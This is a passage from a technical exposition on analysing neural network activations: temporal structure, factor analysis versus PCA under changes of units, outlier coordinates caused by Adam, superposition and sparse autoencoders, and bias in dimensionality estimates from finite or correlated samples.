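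A second unit can fix this if the persistent noise is private, meaning that the noise in one unit is unrelated to the noise in the other. The covariance between unit 1 now and unit 2 one step earlier then depends only on the shared state, and in this example it is zero. This does not work for an omitted topic or style, which persists and affects many units at once.

Persistent noise also makes estimates look more certain than they are. *Autocorrelated measurement processes and inference for ordinary differential equation models* (2022) starts with the simple case of estimating a constant mean from errors that keep a fraction $\rho$ of their value. With many observations, the true variance of the estimate exceeds the variance calculated for independent errors by a factor of

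$$\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

For $\rho = 0.9$ the factor is 19, so 2,000 tokens carry about as much information about the mean as 105 independent ones. The same paper shows that a wrong model can create such errors by itself. Fitting one type of S-shaped growth curve to data from another leaves residuals that stay positive for a while and then stay negative. A linear rule fitted to a nonlinear network could leave similar runs of residuals with the same sign.

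There is direct evidence that part of the error in a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) reconstruction of language model activations is predictable from earlier tokens in the same text. An SAE reconstructs each token's activation without using the tokens before it. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) added a correction based on the SAE's features from earlier tokens, and this reduced the error for the current token. The improvement disappeared when the earlier features came from shuffled documents.

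### Temporal Feature Analysis

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) traces this problem to the SAE's training objective, which adds up a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty for each token. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is the negative logarithm of a prior probability, so adding separate penalties corresponds to multiplying separate priors. The combined prior therefore assumes that features are independent across tokens and have the same distribution at every position. An SAE can still find correlated features, but the prior does not reward it for using the correlations.

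Lubana and colleagues compared this assumption with activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first estimated the number of active dimensions at each token position from many texts. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the average of $xx^\top$ over activations scaled to length 1, the estimate is

$$d = \frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

The dimensionality estimate equals $k$ when the activations spread evenly over $k$ directions. It rose steadily with position. The control was a stationary surrogate, an artificial version of the data whose statistics do not depend on position, made by shuffling the order of the activations within each text. Its dimensionality stayed nearly constant.

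The rise shows that early and late positions differ, but it may not mean that later activations contain more concepts. The calculation does not subtract the mean, so if a constant offset made up half of each activation's squared length, the estimate could not exceed 4, however varied the rest was. The estimate would therefore also rise if the offset weakened later in the text.

For correlations over time, they measured the cosine similarity between activations 5 to 20 tokens apart. The surrogate here replaced each similarity with the average for its distance, which keeps the typical persistence but removes any dependence on position. The real similarities varied visibly along the text. A single transition matrix fitted to all positions would average over these differences.

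In a third measurement, Lubana and colleagues projected $x_t$ onto the subspace spanned by the preceding activations. With a context of 500 tokens, this subspace accounted for up to 80% of the variance. The projection uses $x_t$ itself to find the best combination of earlier activations, so it is not a forecast. Some overlap would also occur by chance. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, 500 unrelated directions would account for about 22% of the variance in randomly oriented vectors, and the overlap would be higher if activations concentrate in a few directions. Lubana and colleagues plot a baseline for comparison, and the gap above it is more informative than the 80% alone.

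Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two parts:

$$x_t = x_{p,t} + x_{n,t}.$$

An attention layer produces the predictable part $x_{p,t}$ by comparing the current activation with earlier ones and taking a weighted average of the earlier ones in a learned feature space. An SAE then encodes the remainder as the new part $x_{n,t}$. Training minimizes the error of the two parts together, with a sparsity penalty only on the new part. The method therefore assumes independence over time only for the new part, rather than for the whole activation. Lubana and colleagues say that even this weaker assumption may be false and suggest relaxing it.

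The paper compares the method to a Kalman filter, which predicts each observation before using it. In this method, however, the current activation helps choose which earlier activations to average. A version trained with only the predictable part explained 29–40% of the variance, depending on the type of text. A true forecast from the same layer, made without the current activation, would probably explain less.

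The full method reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary SAEs. The predictable part made up 74–81% of the reconstruction's length but explained only 11–17% of the variance, while the new part explained 64–66%. A large, slowly changing offset can produce this difference because it adds a lot of length but little variance. The share of length is not comparable to Lubana and colleagues' earlier figure of 80%, which was a share of variance, although they describe the two as in line.

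### What the two parts capture in stories and ambiguous sentences

Lubana and colleagues tested on short stories whether the split separates slow from fast changes. They divided the variation in activations over each story into low and high frequencies, each with about half of the signal, and compared both halves with each method's features. The scores below range from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (a perfect match).

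| Features | Similarity to slow half | Similarity to fast half |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

In a second test, GPT-5 wrote 50 stories with sudden changes of event and labeled the boundaries. The predictable part was much more similar for tokens within one event than for tokens from different events. For the new part and the SAEs, similarity was low in both cases, and clustering their features mostly grouped tokens by word. Averaging over earlier tokens makes almost any signal slower and smoother, so a plain moving average would be a useful baseline for both tests.

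Garden-path sentences are grammatical but mislead the reader at first. In "The old man the boat", "the old man" looks like a noun phrase until the sentence ends and "man" turns out to be the verb. Clustering the SAE features grouped the words according to the misleading reading, while the predictable part linked them according to the correct one. Lubana and colleagues compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". For the predictable part, similarities between the subject, verb and object were almost the same in both versions, but they changed considerably for the new part and the SAEs.

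They take this stability as a sign that the predictable part keeps the possible readings open until the object arrives, but a component unaffected by the ambiguity would be equally stable. In a causal transformer, the activation at "man" also cannot depend on "the boat", which comes later, so any correct reading at that point must come from the first three words and what the model learned in training.

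One experiment tested whether the predictable part affects the output. The model read a 500-token random walk on a 3-by-3 grid, with a word for each node, and learned from it which words could follow which. Lubana and colleagues then replaced the final token's representation with that of a different node, using either the predictable part or the new part. Using the predictable part changed the model's next-word predictions as the grid implied for four of the nine nodes. Using the new part also worked for two of those four.

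The new part's features respond to recognizable subjects such as optimism, universities and slang, much like those of an ordinary SAE, so it is clearly not noise in the everyday sense. Its effective dimensionality is about 400, compared with 20–30 for the predictable part. An analyst who kept only a few slow shared modes would discard most of what the model represents about the current word.

The boundary between the parts depends on the training method as well as the data. In Llama, the new part often took over the reconstruction during training until Lubana and colleagues changed the rule that enforces sparsity. It also accounted for most of the signal in a deeper layer, about 81% of the way through the network. Lubana and colleagues suggest that deep layers discard context that is no longer needed to predict the next token.

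### Does the discarded variation matter?

A component's share of the variance does not show how much the network depends on it. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, tested this by intervening on what was left of the residual stream after removing the direction that directly raises the score of the predicted token, then the 12 directions along which prompts differed most, then the next 16. The remainder still spans thousands of dimensions.

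During generation, the remainder is the sum of a constant part, which is its average over the generated tokens, and a part that changes with each token. Across ten models, the constant part made up between 30% and 82% of the remainder's squared length. To test the changing part, Guda found the 64 directions (ten in Mistral 7B) along which the remainder varied most from token to token. At every step, Guda then used a random rotation to mix the activation's coordinates along these directions, which preserved the activation's length but scrambled the information in it. The table compares the results with those of rotating other directions. A failure is an incoherent, fragmentary or degenerate output.

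| Rotated directions | Number of directions | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Most varied between prompts | 12 | 6.1% |
| Next most varied between prompts | 16 | 4.0% |
| Most varied between prompts, within the remainder | 33–51 | 9.0% |
| Random | 12 | 2.1% |
| Most varied between tokens, within the remainder | 64 (10 in Mistral 7B) | 92.3% |

The 92.3% excludes 44 cases that Guda could not classify because the model already produced degenerate text without any intervention. Six models failed every time, and the other four failed in 58.8% to 97.5% of cases. The number of rotated directions does not fully explain the difference, because Mistral 7B failed in most cases with only ten. The amount of variation in those directions might explain it. Guda chose the directions along which the activation changes most, so scrambling them could be a larger disturbance than scrambling 12 random directions.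 A control with a disturbance of equal size would test this.

The experiment shows that a direction can matter a great deal even if it contributes little to the differences between prompts, but not that small variations are important in general. A factor model fitted along the tokens of a text would have many of the same directions among its leading shared modes.

In another test, Guda replaced the entire remainder with its value from the previous step, and every output diverged by the second token. This is less surprising, because the remainder is almost the whole residual stream, so replacing it removed most of what the model had computed about the current token. Guda attributes the effect to the changing part, but did not replace that part alone.

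Scrambling the entire remainder in an early layer better shows what low-variance directions do. It left only 6.1% of outputs unchanged, compared with 38.8% when Guda halved the remainder's size but kept its direction. Most of the changed outputs were still coherent. Each low-variance direction may contribute very little, but thousands of them together helped determine which coherent continuation the model produced.

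Recurrent networks allow a more specific test, because their connections are available as a single matrix. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to move along a virtual track and stop in a reward zone. On half the trials no signal marked the zone, so the network had to estimate its location by adding up its speed over time. The network's activity followed a low-dimensional loop, and the first two principal components were enough to decode the location.

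When all but the first four components of its activity were held constant, the network still tracked location, but its behaviour was impaired. It needed 15 components to collect more than 99% of the rewards, and more than 35 at speeds not used in training. The sixth component explained only 4.1% of the variance, but holding it constant reduced performance by 93% when the signal was absent.

The connections had a similar structure. Hawes and Nolan used singular value decomposition to write the connection matrix as a sum of modes, ordered by strength. Five modes were enough for more than 75% of the rewards at the usual speeds, but exceeding 99% took at least 224. To find out what the weaker modes did, they changed the speed for one step, which pushed the location estimate in the two strongest modes off its correct value. The full network corrected most of the error one step later, but the error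 remained when only the two strongest modes were left.

Removing any of a network's connections may worsen its performance, whatever those connections do. In this network, increasing every recurrent weight by 10% cut rewards to 12.8%. The most specific evidence comes from removing only some of the influences between modes. Removing the weaker modes' inputs to either of the two strongest modes quickly cut rewards to zero on trials without the signal, while removing the inputs to weaker modes had almost no effect. In a two-dimensional maze, networks with 64 modes collected as many rewards as full networks but took less efficient routes and represented their location less accurately.

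A low-rank model fitted to such a network's activity could describe the location estimate well but leave the corrections in its residuals. The corrections would look like small, unstructured noise, even though the network's estimate would not stay accurate without them.

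## Does the result depend on what the units are?

Factor analysis assigns private variance to individual units, so its results depend on which directions in activation space count as units. In the earlier three-unit example, the loadings were 2, 1 and 1, and the private variances were 1, 1 and 16. Suppose an analyst turns the axes of units 1 and 3 by 45 degrees and leaves unit 2 alone:

$$y_1 = \frac{x_1 + x_3}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad y_2 = x_2, \qquad y_3 = \frac{x_3 - x_1}{\sqrt 2}.$$

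The new units contain the same information, and turning the axes back recovers the old ones. But the noise in $x_1$ and $x_3$ now enters both $y_1$ and $y_3$, which gives their noise a covariance of $(16-1)/2 = 7.5$. The shared factor has loadings of about 2.12 and −0.71 on these units and contributes −1.5, so the measured covariance is 6. The covariances with $y_2$ are 2.12 and −0.71. The rule that recovered the first loading before now gives

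$$w_1^2 = \frac{C_{12}\,C_{13}}{C_{23}} = \frac{2.12 \times 6}{-0.71} = -18.$$

No one-factor model fits, because a squared loading can't be negative. Even a 5-degree rotation rules out a one-factor model, because the rule then gives one unit a squared loading of 7.6, which is more than its total variance of 5.4.

Two factors can fit the rotated data. In one fit, the first factor is the original one, and the second has a loading of 2.74 on both $y_1$ and $y_3$. Every unit has a private variance of 1. Shared variance rises from 25% of the total to 88%. The network is the same, but most of the noise that was private to unit 3 has become a shared mode.

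### Which results survive a change of units

PCA has the opposite weakness. Rotating the units preserves distances and variances, so PCA finds the same directions, expressed in the new coordinates. Rescaling the units changes the directions. In the original example, the first principal component was $(0.17, 0.09, 0.98)$. Dividing each unit by its standard deviation changes it to $(0.67, 0.66, 0.35)$, so the third unit goes from the largest weight to the smallest. Factor analysis adjusts its estimates to the new scale. Dividing the third unit by 4 reduces its loading to 0.25 and its private variance to 1, but its shared fraction stays at 6%.

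A full linear map between successive activations depends less on the choice of units. Its eigenvalues stay the same under any invertible change of units, just as those of $A$ do under a change of latent coordinates. This holds only if the covariance matrix is invertible, which requires more tokens than units. With fewer tokens, the fit is not unique. A common choice is the matrix with the smallest sum of squared entries, but its eigenvalues generally stay the same only under rotation.

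Truncated DMD is also guaranteed to give the same eigenvalues only under rotation, because rescaling units can change which directions it keeps. Suppose unit 1 has variance 1 and carries over 90% of its value to the next step, while unit 2 is independent noise at each step with variance 4. If DMD keeps one direction, it keeps unit 2 and finds an eigenvalue near 0. After unit 2 is divided by 4, DMD keeps unit 1 and finds 0.9. The full regression finds both eigenvalues with or without the rescaling.

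| Result | Rotating the units | Rescaling each unit | Any invertible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA and probabilistic PCA modes | Survive | Change | Change |
| K-means clusters | Survive | Change | Change |
| Shared fractions from factor analysis | Change | Survive | Change |
| Eigenvalues of a full linear map | Survive | Survive | Survive |
| Which entries of that map are zero | Changes | Survives | Changes |
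| Eigenvalues from truncated DMD | Survive | Change | Change |
| Eigenvalues of a linear dynamical system with diagonal $R$ | Change | Survive | Change |

In the last row, rotation makes the true $R$ non-diagonal, so the refitted model may attribute some of the noise to the latent state.

### When a coordinate has a standing of its own

The network applies a nonlinear function to each MLP neuron separately, so the neurons are not an arbitrary choice of axes. ReLU, a common such function, replaces negative numbers with zero and turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate the axes so that $(1, -1)$ becomes $(\sqrt 2, 0)$, ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. Rotating the axes therefore changes what the network computes.

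The residual stream has no such function between its coordinates. Elhage and colleagues checked this on a model with 200 million parameters. They first gave its normalization layers a single learned scale, so that the layers would not depend on the axes, and then applied a random rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. The loss changed far less than it does between training runs with different random seeds. The original and the rotated model compute the same function, but factor analysis would generally assign them different private variances.

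Despite this freedom, the trained coordinates were not alike. In a typical layer, 20–60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at some point in the test texts. To measure this without a threshold, Elhage and colleagues treated the entries of one activation as a sample and computed its kurtosis,

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac1n\sum_j (x_j - m)^4}{\left(\frac1n\sum_j (x_j - m)^2\right)^2},$$

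where $n$ is the number of coordinates and $m$ is the mean of the entries. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and close to $n$ if one entry dwarfs the rest. If each feature pointed in a random direction, it should average about 3. The measured values were far higher, and fell almost exactly to 3 after a random rotation. The model thus has a privileged basis, meaning that its coordinate axes differ systematically from other directions.

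However, high kurtosis does not show that coordinates have private noise. A coordinate that equals 50 at every token raises the kurtosis but has no variance, so subtracting the mean removes it. A few extreme coordinates also don't show that the other thousand are meaningful.

### Why a few coordinates stand out

Adam is the main suspected reason that the choice of axes matters, because it divides each coordinate's step by the recent size of that coordinate's gradients. Suppose the first gradient is $(3, 1)$. Plain gradient descent moves along $(3, 1)$ whatever the axes are. Adam rescales both entries to the same size and moves along $(1, 1)$. If one axis had pointed along the gradient, Adam would have moved along the gradient too.

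*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) attributes the dependence to Adam squaring each gradient entry, because squaring the entries and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first. Singh trained copies of a transformer that initially differed only by a rotation inside each attention head, which did not change their outputs. Under Adam, the copies diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the relevant products of their attention weights differed by 56%. This shows that Adam depends on the axes, but the experiment concerned attention heads, not outliers in the residual stream.

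Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested the residual stream directly by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). With Adam, the kurtosis of the activations rose to more than 100 above 3, the value for a normal distribution. With SGD it stayed near 3, though SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They conclude that Adam causes the privileged basis.

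A larger set of experiments shows that Adam is only part of the explanation. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained 130-million-parameter models with different optimizers and architectures in *From Attention to Activation*. Their optimizer, OrthoAdam, rotates the gradients with a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step from the rotated gradients and rotates the step back. They also modified softmax, the function that makes a head's attention weights sum to 1, so that a head can attend to nothing.

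| Optimizer | Scale in normalization layers | Softmax | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Single | Modified | 140 |
| RMSProp, which also rescales each coordinate | Single | Modified | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum | Single | Modified | 5.0 |
| SGD | Single | Modified | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | Single | Modified | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate | Modified | 380.9 |
| OrthoAdam | Single | Standard | 323.0 |

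OrthoAdam removed the outliers with almost no loss of accuracy, but only when combined with the other two changes. Kaul and colleagues treat outliers and excessive attention to the first token as separate problems, but their results for a Llama-style model make that doubtful. Kurtosis beyond the first token was about 170 with neither OrthoAdam nor the modified softmax, 170 with OrthoAdam alone, 181 with the modified softmax alone and 6.9 with both.

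Milder changes to training also help. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that kurtosis grows less with a lower learning rate, a larger constant in the denominator of Adam's step, or SOAP, an optimizer that does not rescale each coordinate separately.

The outliers may also be useful. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found fixed coordinates with unusually large values on most tokens in four large models, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS. They argue that these coordinates control the size of the others. Normalization divides the whole activation by its root mean square, so if 4,095 coordinates have size 1 and one has size 1,000, the 4,095 shrink to about 6% of their former size. The layer can then multiply the outlier by a tiny learned weight, such as 0.006, so that it has little direct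 effect.

Training diverged when Qiu and colleagues capped residual values at 100 in a 2-billion-parameter model. In a model that already had gates in its attention layers, adding gates that rescale activations after normalization reduced the largest value from 2,800 to 430 and slightly improved the loss. The network therefore seems to need the rescaling but not the outliers. When each coordinate has its own weight, a large value can produce this rescaling most easily if it lies along a single axis, which may be why such weights brought the outliers back in the OrthoAdam experiment.

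Which coordinates become outliers depends largely on chance during training. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed. The three largest coordinates at the token where the extreme values occur, usually the first token, were different in every run, so coordinate 357 can be an outlier in one run and not in another. In the run the paper followed in detail, these coordinates were the three largest from about step 4,000 of 143,000 onward.

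Coordinates with extreme values can create a shared mode. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), the most extreme values occur in a few coordinates that consistently spike together. Suppose two coordinates reach 1,000 at the first of 2,000 tokens and stay near zero afterwards. Their variances and covariance are all about 500, so the leading mode may describe a single token.

### More features than units

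Coordinates can also be poor units because a network may represent more features than it has dimensions. Under this hypothesis, called superposition, each feature has its own direction and the directions overlap, which does little harm if few features are active at once.

Three features can share two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

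If the features vary independently with variance 1, the covariance matrix of the units is

$$d_1d_1^\top + d_2d_2^\top + d_3d_3^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The units are uncorrelated, so factor analysis classifies all their variance as private, even though two of the three features affect both units and neither unit has any noise. PCA finds no preferred direction either. The information about the features is in the shape of the distribution, which has three arms, and a covariance matrix does not capture that shape.

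Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. To separate such mixtures, they trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on 8 billion activations, with between 512 and 131,072 features. An SAE approximates each activation as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

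where $b$ is a fixed offset, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is its strength, which is zero for most features at most tokens.

Neurons can respond to unrelated things even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires in one context, the average loss is about 0.8. If it fires in two, the loss is about 0.7, because only two tokens remain possible whether the neuron is on or off. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires in two contexts.

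### What private variance means for each kind of unit

MLP neurons are the best candidates for units of the computation because the nonlinearity fixes their axes. But a neuron's private variance may combine several unrelated features, each of which also contributes to other neurons.

Residual coordinates are convenient because every layer reads from the same stream, and Shafran and colleagues used them for their mixtures of factor analyzers. The diagonal noise matrix in those models makes the result depend on the axes. An analyst could measure this dependence by fitting the same model to the original activations and to randomly rotated copies, then comparing the probabilities the fitted models give to held-out texts. If the original axes did no better than the rotated ones once the outlier coordinates were removed, private variance in the remaining coordinates would have no special meaning.

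SAE features are often easier to interpret than neurons, but they capture activations incompletely and depend on the SAE's size and training data. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of the computation. An analysis of the features alone would leave out whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, and much of this error is predictable from the activation itself, so it is not random noise. A larger SAE may also replace one feature for cats with separate features for Siamese and Persian cats, which would spread the variance of one unit over several.

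Shafran and colleagues compared how much of each decomposition people or a language model could interpret, weighting each part by its length. The mixtures scored 0.96 and the SAEs 0.29, but the judges used a different test for each method. They compared an SAE feature's existing description with the text, while for a mixture's local offset they checked whether nearby activations shared a theme.

Because features are rarely active, they can also look less related than they are. Suppose two on-off features are each active at 1% of tokens, and one is active at 10% of the tokens where the other is. That is ten times the rate expected by chance, but their correlation is only 0.09, so each explains less than 1% of the other's variance. Factor analysis would classify almost all of each feature's variance as private.

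Principal components are uncorrelated by construction, so factor analysis of them finds no shared factors, and all their variance counts as private. The components are still useful for estimating dynamics, because one component's value in a row can predict another's value in the next row even when the two are uncorrelated within a row.

| Units | What fixes the axes | What private variance means |
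|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | The nonlinearity | Variation in a possible mixture of features that the shared factors miss |
| Residual coordinates | Training, at least for a few coordinates | Variation along an axis that may be arbitrary |
| SAE features | The SAE's objective, size and training data | Activity that the shared factors do not predict linearly, excluding the reconstruction error |
| Principal components | The covariance of the chosen data | All the variance |

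## How do the number and choice of tokens, texts and units change the result?

Every table of activations is a sample of the tokens, texts and units that an analyst could have recorded. Sampling affects even the simplest summary, the number of dimensions that the activations occupy. The usual measure is the participation ratio. If the covariance matrix $C$ has eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, it is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

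The ratio equals $k$ if the variance spreads evenly over $k$ directions, and a very small extra eigenvalue hardly changes it. Lubana and colleagues used the same calculation, apart from centring and scaling, to show that dimensionality rises with token position.

### Small samples look low-dimensional

Suppose a layer has 4,096 independent units, each with variance 1, so that the true ratio is 4,096. The numerator is the squared total variance, $4096^2$, which even a small sample estimates well. The denominator is the sum of all the squared entries of $C$. The true off-diagonal entries are zero, but with $P$ independent samples each estimate has a random error with variance $1/P$, and squaring makes every error positive. There are almost $4096^2$ such entries, so

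$$\mathrm{PR} \approx \frac{4096^2}{4096 + 4096^2/P} = \frac{4096\,P}{4096+P}.$$

This gives about 804 dimensions for 1,000 samples and 3,935 for 100,000. With 1,000 samples, unrelated units seem to occupy a fifth of their true number of dimensions.

Amin (2026) derives a more general formula for normally distributed data in *Structure is in the zoom*. If the true participation ratio is $d$, then $n$ samples give about $d(n-1)/(d+n)$, whatever the individual eigenvalues are. Neuroscientists often plot the participation ratio against sample size on logarithmic axes and treat the slope as a property of the neural code. Under this formula the slope is about $d/(d+n)$, so for the 4,096 units it falls from 0.80 near 1,000 samples to 0.04 near 100,000.

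Amin found three different slopes in one recording of 11,311 neurons in mouse visual cortex. Adding randomly chosen presentations of moving stripes gave a slope of 0.25, which is almost entirely an effect of sample size. Adding neighbouring neurons gave 0.35, and adding random neurons gave nearly the same slope. Adding the presentations one direction of movement at a time gave 0.30, while random subsets of the same sizes gave 0.07, so most of that slope came from structure in the data.

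### Correcting the estimate

An analyst could solve the formula for $d$, but with few samples, a small error in the measured ratio causes a large error in $d$. With 100 samples, the 4,096 units give a ratio of about 96.6. A ratio 1% higher would give a $d$ of about 7,000.

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, instead remove the bias from the numerator and denominator separately. For activations with mean zero, the denominator is the average of $(x_i^\top x_j)^2$ over pairs of rows. If $i$ and $j$ are different, independent rows, the term's expected value is the true denominator, 4,096 in the example. If $i = j$, the term is the fourth power of the activation's length, about $4096^2$. These self-pairs are a fraction $1/P$ of all pairs and produce all of the excess, so the corrected estimator leaves them out. If the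 mean has to be estimated and subtracted, the correction also uses similar averages over three and four different rows, so it needs at least four samples. The ratio of the two unbiased estimates still has a small bias.

The same problem affects columns when the recorded units are themselves a sample from a larger population. For $P$ rows and $Q$ units, Chun and colleagues give the approximation

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac1P + \frac1Q + \frac1{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}}.$$

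In a simulation with a true dimensionality of 50, this predicts an estimate of about 29 for 200 stimuli and 100 neurons. The estimator that corrects both rows and columns instead stayed near 50 over a wide range of sample sizes.

An analyst who has recorded a whole layer of a language model usually wants to apply only the row correction, because the column correction estimates the dimensionality of an unlimited population of similar units. For 4,096 independent units, that dimensionality is infinite, even though the layer has only 4,096 dimensions.

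Chun and colleagues tested the estimators on a Llama 3 model with 4,096-dimensional activations. They used 483 sentences in each of nine languages and recorded the last token of each sentence. They drew random subsets of the sentences and estimated the dimensionality of the last layer. The row-corrected estimate barely changed with the number of sentences, while the uncorrected one depended on it strongly. Correcting only the columns made almost no difference. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected estimates were far too low, because 48 centred activations cannot span more than 47 dimensions, but they still showed the same broad pattern across layers.

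The test shows that the estimate is stable, but it can't show that the estimate is accurate, because nobody knows the true dimensionality of these activations. The test also covers only the ends of sentences.

### Cancelling noise with two halves

Noise adds dimensions. Chun and colleagues correct for this by using two recordings of the same stimuli and replacing each product of two activations with a product of one activation from each recording. Noise that is independent between the recordings then cancels on average, but shared noise, such as slow drift, does not.

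Rerunning a language model on the same text produces almost no noise, but the analyst can choose what to treat as noise. For example, to count the dimensions that distinguish 500 words, one could record the activations for each word in two unrelated documents. The effects of context would then cancel as noise does. If both contexts came from the same document, the effects of their shared topic would remain.

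Splitting the data also removes the sampling bias. The analyst estimates the covariance matrix separately from two halves of the documents, $C^{(1)}$ and $C^{(2)}$, and uses

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i C^{(1)}_{ii}\right)\left(\sum_i C^{(2)}_{ii}\right)}{\sum_{i,j} C^{(1)}_{ij}C^{(2)}_{ij}}.$$

The errors in the two halves are independent, so their products are negative as often as they are positive. For the 4,096 independent units, the expected denominator is 4,096 at any sample size.

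### A million tokens can be a small sample

The corrections require independent samples, and nearby tokens in a text are correlated. Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, define an autocorrelation time for neural activity, which is roughly how long one must wait for another independent sample. For one row per token it is

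$$\tau = \sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty}\rho_k^2,$$

where $\rho_k$ is the correlation between values $k$ tokens apart. If each unit keeps 90% of its value from one token to the next, $\tau$ is about 9.5, so 2,000 tokens count as about 210 independent samples. (The earlier figure of 105 was for estimating a mean, where the calculation uses $\rho_k$ without squaring it.) For 4,096 such units that do not affect one another, the uncorrected participation ratio would be about 200. With 2,000 independent samples it would be about 1,340.

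Persistence across a whole document lowers the participation ratio even more. Suppose half of each unit's variance comes from a value that stays fixed throughout a document, the other half comes from a value that is new at every token, and the 4,096 units are independent of one another. A million tokens from 10,000 documents then give a participation ratio of about 3,700, but a million tokens from 100 documents give about 360. Longer documents would hardly help, since 100 documents would still provide only 100 independent values of each unit's persistent half.

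To correct this, the average should include only pairs of tokens from different documents. Splitting the data by document has the same effect. Leaving out only the pairs that match a token with itself is not enough, because two different tokens from the same document are also related.

Held-out data must consist of whole documents. If an analyst holds out random tokens, most of them have close neighbours in the data used for fitting. A factor that describes the topic of one document will improve predictions for the held-out tokens of that document, so it will seem to be a general feature of the model.

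Dependence can also mislead significance tests. Amin assigned meaningless labels to the stimulus presentations in two recordings and tested whether the labels affected dimensionality. With random labels, 2% and 7% of the tests were significant at the 5% level, as expected. When each block of 50 consecutive presentations shared a label, 28–52% of the tests were significant, because the activity drifted slowly over time. Tokens from one document resemble such a block, so a permutation test on language model activations should shuffle documents instead of individual tokens.

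### Do different texts use different directions?

A sample with many tokens may still cover only a few kinds of text. To see whether this matters, Amin repeated the comparison from the mouse recording on four Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Amin used 32 prompts on each of eight topics, including law, medicine and sports, and took one activation from the last token of each prompt. If activations from all topics used the same directions equally, adding topics one at a time would raise the participation ratio no faster than adding random prompts.

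At every layer of all four models, the participation ratio rose faster when topics were added than when a random sample was enlarged. In late layers the log-log slope was about 0.08 to 0.10 higher, averaged over many orders of adding the topics. Going from one topic to eight therefore raised the ratio about 20% more than making a random sample eight times larger. This difference is modest compared with the effect of sample size, which alone gave slopes between 0.11 and 0.80.

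Part of the effect came from the words that ended the prompts. In an earlier test with eight prompts per topic, Amin added the topics in alphabetical order and got a slope 0.62 higher at the embedding layer. The first topic was arithmetic, whose prompts all ended in one of two words, so the first few activations spanned almost no dimensions. Averaged over 200 topic orders, the slope was higher by 0.035 to 0.105, depending on the layer. In the larger test, giving every topic the same number of different final tokens removed the effect at the embedding layer but only 5–15% of it in late layers.

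Differences in the topics' average activations alone could explain the effect, so Amin removed the directions along which those averages differed. A linear classifier could then no longer identify the topic, but the effect remained significant at 28 of 33 layers in the largest model. Prompts on different topics therefore also varied along different directions around their averages, so a factor model fitted to legal texts may miss modes that matter in sports reports.

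*Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space* (2024) describes an informal experiment by the blogger tailcalled, who looked for directions specific to particular texts. Tailcalled combined the activations from all layers for one text and found their leading directions, then restricted what every layer could write to those directions and looked for the smallest number that let the model predict the text as well as before. A text about the meaning of life needed 1,886 of the 4,096 dimensions. Across four texts, the overlap between two subspaces was within about 1% of the overlap expected from random subspaces of the same sizes.

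tailcalled calls this a null result, and it is weak evidence. The text had only about 70 tokens, so 32 layers gave roughly 2,300 activations, which cannot span many more dimensions than the test required. Combining the layers could also have hidden differences between texts that exist in only some of them. In a larger sample of 1,291 generated texts, every dimension seemed to be in use in about half of the texts or more. That fits with Amin's results if topics use the same directions to different degrees and few directions belong to a single topic.

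### How many units, and which ones

In factor analysis, whether a unit's variance counts as shared depends on which other units the analyst includes. If a unit varies together with only one other unit and the analyst leaves that other unit out, all of the first unit's variance looks private.

*Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* measured how results change with the numbers of neurons and trials. It defined shared dimensionality as the number of modes needed to explain 95% of the shared variance. In recordings of up to 80 neurons from monkey visual cortex, shared dimensionality kept rising with more neurons or trials, but the shared fraction of the variance stayed about the same. The strongest mode explained over 60% of the shared variance, and each new mode added little.

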